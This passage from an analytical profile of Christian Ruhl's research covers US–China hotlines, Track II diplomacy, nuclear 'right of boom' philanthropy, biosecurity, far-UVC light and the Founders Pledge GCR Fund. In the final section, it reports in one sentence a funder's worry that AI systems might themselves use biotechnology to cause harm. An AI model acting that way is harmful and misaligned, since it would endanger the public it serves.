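The second example shows the main problem with the proposal. A government that didn't answer for 24 hours in 2001 can't be counted on to answer within minutes. Ruhl acknowledged that Beijing ignores calls, and thought this was a further reason to build a shared habit of using hotlines. By his own account, though, Washington and Moscow developed that habit because of the Cuban missile crisis, and he didn't want to wait for a similar crisis involving AI. His domestic model for the training-run proposal was a US order that made companies report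 such runs to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the two countries don't seem to have set up the channel that Ruhl proposed. Around the time of the meeting, China had given no substantive reply to three other American proposals on reducing strategic risk, according to *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024). In 2026, Tech Policy Press urged Trump and Xi to open official channels on AI risks at their Beijing summit. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, online by July 2026, recommended a dedicated channel because none existed.

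U.S. and Chinese officials were due to discuss AI risks again, apparently in September 2026. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, suggested turning such meetings into a regular, narrow dialogue like one the two militaries already have on safety at sea. It's unclear whether the September talks led to such a dialogue or to an incident channel.

### Track II diplomacy

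Ruhl's hotline study recommended paying for unofficial talks to find out why China doesn't answer hotline calls. Such talks are called Track II diplomacy when the participants are non-officials, and Track 1.5 when officials also take part. The distinction is blurry because both kinds of participant usually brief their governments. In July 2024 Ruhl published Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, which sets out seven ways talks might reduce the risk of catastrophe. By then Founders Pledge had already made or advised on grants to several dialogues.

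| Purpose | How it might reduce risk | Ruhl's example |
|---|---|---|
| Information and trust | Each side has less reason to arm out of fear | Chinese delegates said that China wouldn't make nuclear threats over Taiwan |
| Problem solving | Outside experts do technical work that diplomats lack time for | Scientists proposed sealed earthquake detectors to monitor nuclear tests |
| Expert communities | People who understand the rival advise or join governments | American and Soviet scientists combined knowledge and political access |
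| Support for official talks | Non-officials test ideas without embarrassing a government | Israeli–Palestinian meetings came before the Oslo Accords |
| Insurance against political change | Talks continue when a new government loses interest | Henry Kissinger learned of Soviet fears about China before entering office |
| Attention to neglected risks | Prominent participants alert leaders in several countries | AI scientists issued a joint statement in Beijing |
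| Crisis backchannels | Participants can contact each other when official lines fail | Chinese fears of an American attack reached Washington in 2020 |

Ruhl thought drawing attention to neglected risks was the strongest of the seven. A foreign donor can't easily fund policy groups in China, but can pay for a meeting that well-connected Chinese experts attend. A session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000. If power in China is as centralized as it was in the Soviet Union, persuading a few people near the top could matter a great deal. Ruhl regarded this comparison as a major uncertainty.

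His best historical evidence comes from the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. The earthquake detectors were a Pugwash idea, and two senior American officials credited it with a breakthrough in the talks that led to the 1963 test ban treaty. The idea may have kept the talks going, but the governments never used the detectors, and the treaty still allowed underground tests, which the detectors would have monitored.

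The 2020 case bears more directly on US–China relations. A former American policymaker told Ruhl that Chinese officials were so worried that they sent signals through unofficial dialogues, and that these signals led to Milley's call. If so, the hotline alone would not have been enough, because Washington learned from the dialogues that there was a reason to call. The account of the dialogues' role comes from one unnamed person.

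One study found that official mediation was 1.2 times as effective when unofficial talks accompanied it, but Ruhl called this weak evidence. Unofficial talks may be more common in conflicts that are easier to resolve. He also declined to rely on psychological research linking contact between groups to less prejudice, because it's unclear how changing a few people's attitudes would affect a whole state.

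Ruhl's theories about how dialogues help are each reasonable, but together they leave few results that would count against a dialogue. If participants build trust, the talks have helped. If they learn that the other side is dishonest, that is useful information. Even spying can be useful if it reassures a government. Ruhl did name some real harms, including disinformation and interference with official diplomacy. He wrote that he had only partly validated the theories, and he didn't rank them all.

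The same difficulty affects Founders Pledge's largest claim for this work. In its 2026 look back, it called the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons the product of "years of patient, often boring work" and said it had funded dialogues that came before the agreement. That timing doesn't show that the dialogues contributed to the agreement, though they may well have.

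## Nuclear war, pandemics and grantmaking

Ruhl's work on hotlines was part of a broader case that donors should fund ways to limit a nuclear war after it starts, as well as ways to prevent one. He made that case in Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom* on 14 February 2023, and in July he expanded it into a long Founders Pledge guide for donors, *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*. "Right of boom" means the time after someone first uses a nuclear weapon, and work aimed at that period includes keeping a small nuclear war small, ending it, sheltering civilians and storing food. Disarmament, non-proliferation and peace campaigns are aimed at the time before, called "left of boom".

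### Why the largest wars matter most

Ruhl combined published estimates to put the chance of nuclear war at about 1 percent a year, though he called all such estimates deeply flawed. If that figure were right and stayed constant, the chance of at least one nuclear war in 50 years would be about 40 percent. He concluded that donors can't rely on prevention alone.

He also argued that the harm from a nuclear war grows faster than the war's size. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs would kill 27 million people directly. It could starve more than 250 million more in a nuclear winter, as soot from burning cities blocked sunlight and ruined harvests. The Hiroshima bomb killed 70,000 to 140,000 people, and 100 times that toll would be 7 to 14 million. In still larger wars, civilization might collapse, and the survivors might never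 rebuild it or might rebuild it under a totalitarian government.

Ruhl said that even if the famine estimate were double the true figure, more than 100 million people could starve. Some skeptics would cut the estimate by much more than half, though. Modeled cooling from the same war ranges from nearly 2°C to very little, mostly near the poles. With so little cooling, most of the famine would not happen.

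One reader of the guide checked the data behind the famine estimate and found that the number of people without food rises roughly in proportion to the soot. If so, harm rises steeply between one bomb and 100, but after that, doubling the soot only about doubles the harm. This weakens Ruhl's wording more than his advice. Even if harm were only proportional to the size of the war, stopping a 100-weapon war from growing to 1,000 weapons would prevent about nine-tenths of the deaths. The claim that the very largest wars are *disproportionately* bad then depends mostly on collapse, which nobody can model well.

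Ruhl also considered the view that the first nuclear strike matters most, because it would break a taboo and lead to many more. He replied that broken norms sometimes recover. Syria's use of chemical weapons in the 2010s brought American-led air strikes and didn't lead to widespread use elsewhere. But in the Second World War, limits on bombing cities collapsed after a few months.

### Why few donors pay to limit a war

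Ruhl searched a database of peace and security grants for any that might count as right of boom. These grants made up at most one-thirtieth of philanthropic spending on nuclear issues. James Acton, co-director of the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy program, thought the true share was lower.

The gap is even wider for work on escalation. About $11 million of the roughly $15 million on Ruhl's list came from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, which funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. That money paid for research on the effects of nuclear war and on growing food after a catastrophe. Very little went to keeping a small war from becoming a large one.

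He offered eight explanations, mostly about politics and habit. Acton told him that people on the left avoid the subject because a controllable nuclear war would be an argument for smaller, more usable weapons. People on the right don't want to look like Dr. Strangelove. Foundation boards worry about appearances, and researchers who expect a refusal don't apply.

Ruhl treated the 30-to-1 ratio as a possible multiplier on the value of a donation, since the first grants in an empty field can go to the best projects. Suppose that spending $x$ on a field brings a benefit of $k \ln x$, a common way to model diminishing returns. The next dollar then brings

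$$\frac{k}{x}$$

A field with one-thirtieth of another's funding offers thirty times the benefit per dollar only if $k$, which measures what money can achieve in a field, is the same for both. If limiting a war is thirty times harder than preventing one, the advantage disappears. A commenter on the February paper doubted that donors could affect escalation at all, because a few leaders make the decisions once a war has begun. Ruhl agreed that this was probably the biggest problem, but he still expected some easy gains because so few people had looked for them.

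Another reader pointed out that governments would spend enormous sums after a war started. With a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a war that prompted $1 trillion of spending, the expected spending is $1 billion a year, far more than all nuclear philanthropy. Ruhl answered that much of this money would come too late. A war could escalate faster than officials or donors can act, and better hotlines, targeting policies and emergency foods take a long time to prepare.

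### Could planning for limited war make war likelier?

Leaders might take more risks if research on limiting nuclear war made such a war look winnable, or if shelters made it look survivable. Ruhl accepted this concern as valid and gave his fullest reply in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He compared right-of-boom work to seatbelts and airbags. Fear of a crash may make people drive more carefully, he said, but drunk drivers and mechanical faults cause crashes anyway, and the Cold War had many accidents and near misses. He added that leaders rarely think about nuclear winter, so making it less likely shouldn't tempt them into war.

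Expected deaths are the chance of war multiplied by the deaths if it happens. A measure that cuts deaths by a fraction $f$ therefore saves lives on average unless it raises the chance of war by a proportion of more than

$$\frac{f}{1-f}$$

A measure that halved deaths in a war would do net harm only if it more than doubled the chance of war. One that cut deaths by 10 percent would do net harm if it raised that chance from 1 percent a year to above 1.11 percent. Nobody could detect a change that small, so modest measures are harder to defend.

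Ruhl's reply works best for nuclear winter. It is weaker for escalation control because, as he had admitted in his hotline study, leaders who believe they can keep a war small have more reason to start one. He also suggested that civil defense would make attackers less sure of what their weapons would do and so less willing to use them, but a reader objected that uncertainty is a common cause of war.

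### How the guide compares grants

Ruhl didn't think anyone could work out how many lives a nuclear grant would save per dollar, so he listed features that should make one grant better than another. He called these impact multipliers. A good grant would aim to reduce the total damage from war, tackle a neglected problem, affect what the great powers do and influence government spending. He also wanted donors to support a mix of approaches that wouldn't all fail together, including some that would still help if deterrence failed.

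His example of influencing governments is the American program that dismantled Soviet weapons after the Cold War. The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation had paid for research that helped shape the law behind it. Ruhl assumed they spent $10 million and deserved 10 percent of the credit for $5 billion of government spending. On those assumptions, each donated dollar moved about $50 of public money, and each donated million eliminated about 75 warheads. The 10 percent is a guess, and two senators were already considering such a law. The program is also one of the best-known successes in nuclear philanthropy, so the average policy grant probably does much worse.

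Ruhl uses the multipliers to compare GCR projects with one another. In *AMA*, he gave this as his answer to the objection about long causal chains. But he also wrote there that GCR work gets little feedback, so donors could use a mistaken multiplier for years without noticing.

His top recommendation was a large research project on deterrence among the United States, Russia and China. Most Cold War theory assumed two main rivals, but the Pentagon expected China to have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. A small project at one institution would cost $250,000 to $500,000 a year, but he thought that $1 million to $10 million a year, spread over several institutions, would achieve much more. He wanted these to include conservative think tanks, to improve the chance of influencing Republican administrations.

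Those were large sums for the field in 2023. Donors had been giving about $47 million a year to nuclear security, about $15 million of it from MacArthur, which was paying out its last nuclear grants. Ruhl expected $30 million to $40 million a year to remain, and pointed out that the film *Oppenheimer* had a $100 million budget. The loss may have been smaller than he thought. Alex Toma of the Peace and Security Funders Group estimated the loss at about $5 million a year after 2023, according to Founders Pledge, which had supported Toma's analysis.

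In 2025 Founders Pledge and three other funders set up the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* (2025). Its first round drew nearly 500 applicants and awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects. That sum is about a third of what MacArthur used to give in a year. Some of it may have come from budgets that already paid for nuclear work, so adding it to the 2023 figures wouldn't give a reliable current total.

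### From nuclear weapons to pathogens

Ruhl had already given a reason to work on biological risks in the nuclear guide, where he argued that abolishing nuclear weapons might make the world more dangerous if states turned to biological weapons instead. Britain and France moved money from biological to nuclear programs between the 1950s and the 1970s, which suggests that they saw the two as partly interchangeable. A stolen pathogen could also do more harm than a stolen nuclear weapon, because it could infect the whole world rather than destroy a single city.

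A reader replied that if nuclear and biological weapons were substitutes, bioweapons work should have grown as nuclear arsenals fell from about 64,000 warheads in 1986 to 9,400 in 2022. That isn't a very good test, because the nuclear states kept more than enough warheads to deter an attack and so had little need for a substitute.

Ruhl's guide to catastrophic biological risks came out on 31 October 2023. He made the same basic argument as he had about nuclear war, that the worst cases would do disproportionate harm but receive disproportionately little funding. Natural selection favors pathogens that spread well, not those that kill the most people, so an engineered pathogen could be far deadlier.

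He based much of the guide on interviews. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, and Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, both told Founders Pledge that officials were too tired of COVID-19 to prepare for something worse. Both know the field well, but their organizations also do the kind of work that Ruhl wanted donors to support.

Details of a dangerous pathogen could help someone make it, so Ruhl left them out of his writing and gave grantmakers a checklist for spotting projects that might spread such details. He favored defenses that work against any pathogen, since donors can support these without discussing which pathogens are the most dangerous.

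### Far-UVC light

One such defense is germicidal ultraviolet light, which damages bacteria and viruses so that they can't reproduce. Some hospitals and schools have used it for decades, at a wavelength of 254 nanometers. That light also harms skin and eyes, so installers shine it above people's heads and rely on air currents to carry germs into it. Far-UVC light has a shorter wavelength, between 200 and 235 nanometers. Proteins absorb it so strongly that it barely gets past the dead outer layer of skin, but it can still penetrate microbes, which are far smaller. If it is safe, installers could shine it through a whole room while people are in it.

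Ruhl and Rosie Bettle compared the two in Founders Pledge's *Are Far-UVC Interventions Overhyped?*, published on 9 January 2024. They measured air cleaning in equivalent air changes per hour, where one air change has the same effect as replacing the room's air once. American buildings typically have one or two per hour.

| | Upper-room light (254 nm) | Full-room far-UVC (mostly 222 nm) |
|---|---|---|
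| Equivalent air changes per hour | About 24–100 | About 128–322 in ideal conditions |
| Estimated cut in disease transmission | 60–80% | 70–90% |
| Skin and eyes | Low risk if installed well | Probably safe, with doubts about long-term effects on eyes |
| Indoor air pollution | Less concern | Can create ozone and other pollutants |
| Suitable rooms | Ceilings above about 7 feet, with moving air | Any height, but shadows block the light |

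Far-UVC has a big lead in cleaning air but only a small one in preventing infections, and a simple model shows why. In a room with well-mixed air and a steady source of germs, suppose that ventilation provides $a$ air changes an hour and the lamps add $u$. The share of germs left in the air is

$$\frac{a}{a+u}$$

If $a$ is 2, upper-room lamps that add 24 air changes leave about 8 percent of the germs, and far-UVC lamps that add 128 leave about 1.5 percent. The older upper-room lamps already remove most of the germs. The model leaves out germs that pass directly between people close together, where far-UVC may have an advantage because it shines on the air between them.

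Ruhl and Bettle estimated about an 85 percent chance that far-UVC has no health risk serious enough to prevent its wide use. They also worried about pollution. A co-author of one modeling study suggested that pollutants from germicidal lamps might do about as much harm as the lamps did good by preventing COVID-19 deaths, but Ruhl and Bettle doubted some of the assumptions.

Their cost figures are weak. They reported about $14 for one air change an hour from germicidal light and $136 from ventilation, but they took the numbers from an unpublished study and, as a reader noticed, didn't specify the room size.

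They concluded that donors' enthusiasm for far-UVC might be misplaced, and advised them to support germicidal light without committing to one wavelength. Their first choice was advocacy for large government studies of whether the lamps reduce disease in real buildings. They also advised against rushing, because catastrophic pandemics are rare. Installing lamps slightly sooner would reduce the total risk only a little, while a safety scare could keep them out of buildings for a very long time.

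A commenter from 1Day Sooner, a health advocacy group, replied that far-UVC needs donors more, because its market is too small to pay for good safety studies. The commenter admitted to a bias, since the group seeks money for such research. The point is still a good one, because researchers already understand the risks of the older lamps fairly well, so even a donor with no preferred wavelength could learn more by funding studies of far-UVC.

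In a 2022 test, far-UVC light cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98.4 percent, close to the result of the simple model above, according to Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*. But real-world evidence on safety and effectiveness was still pending, according to *Exploring Far-UVC*, a summary of a report by the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity.

### The GCR Fund

The GCR Fund began in October 2022 with a focus on relations between the great powers. Founders Pledge wanted it to share the cost of projects too large for one donor, and to appeal both to people who care about the distant future and to people who want to prevent deaths now. Ruhl used the multipliers to look for grants. He expected the fund would often have to help researchers design projects, because few people were working on the worst cases.

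His best-documented large grant went to Averting Armageddon, a project on limiting nuclear war led by Acton and Ankit Panda at the Carnegie Endowment. Ruhl told 80,000 Hours that Founders Pledge was giving it $2.4 million over three years. The GCR Fund's totals leave only about $1.9 million for all its grants before 2025, so it can't have paid the full amount by then, and other Founders Pledge money presumably covered some of it. According to Founders Pledge, its members also gave $160,000 that helped restart in-person Track II talks between the United States and China after a four-year gap.

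In 2025 the fund gave $400,000 for a one-year project, run by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and the American Enterprise Institute, on how to end a nuclear war. Founders Pledge developed the proposal with Jeffrey Lewis of the Martin Center and says it was based on Ruhl's right-of-boom research. This is the clearest link between his writing and a particular grant, though the award may have come after he left.

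Acton, Panda and Lewis had all reviewed the right-of-boom paper, and Ruhl had quoted Acton as evidence that the work was neglected. In such a small field, the people best able to judge an idea are often those who could carry it out, but experts who helped make the case for this work later received money to do it.

The fund gave $1.67 million to ten projects in 2025. Ruhl left that June, so he shouldn't get credit for the whole year's grants. But the impact report lists him as "co-Fund lead for 2025 & part of 2026". He may have kept some role after changing jobs, or the dates may be wrong.

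Donors gave the fund $8.25 million in 2025, about three times what it had raised in all previous years combined. In early December it still held $7.46 million, twice the total it had ever granted.

Libbie Prescott, a molecular biologist and former US diplomat, became head of the program, according to Founders Pledge's *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott*. By July 2026, Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* listed Matt Lerner, who also runs the charity's research team, as program lead and no longer listed Prescott. The program still supports unofficial talks between rival powers, as it did under Ruhl.

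### Biosecurity at Coefficient Giving

Ruhl now works for Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, which said in a 2026 call for proposals that it expected to direct more than $100 million in grants that year. That is nearly 30 times what the GCR Fund had granted in total by the end of 2025.

The team wanted projects that would prevent engineered biological threats or improve the response if prevention failed. It worried that AI could make biological weapons easier to build, and that AI systems might themselves use biotechnology to cause harm. It also warned that well-meaning scientists could create mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones and which immune systems might not recognize.

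The call doesn't name Ruhl or describe his part in the team's work. Founders Pledge does name him in its account of a 2025 grant, but that $400,000 was for research on ending a nuclear war.
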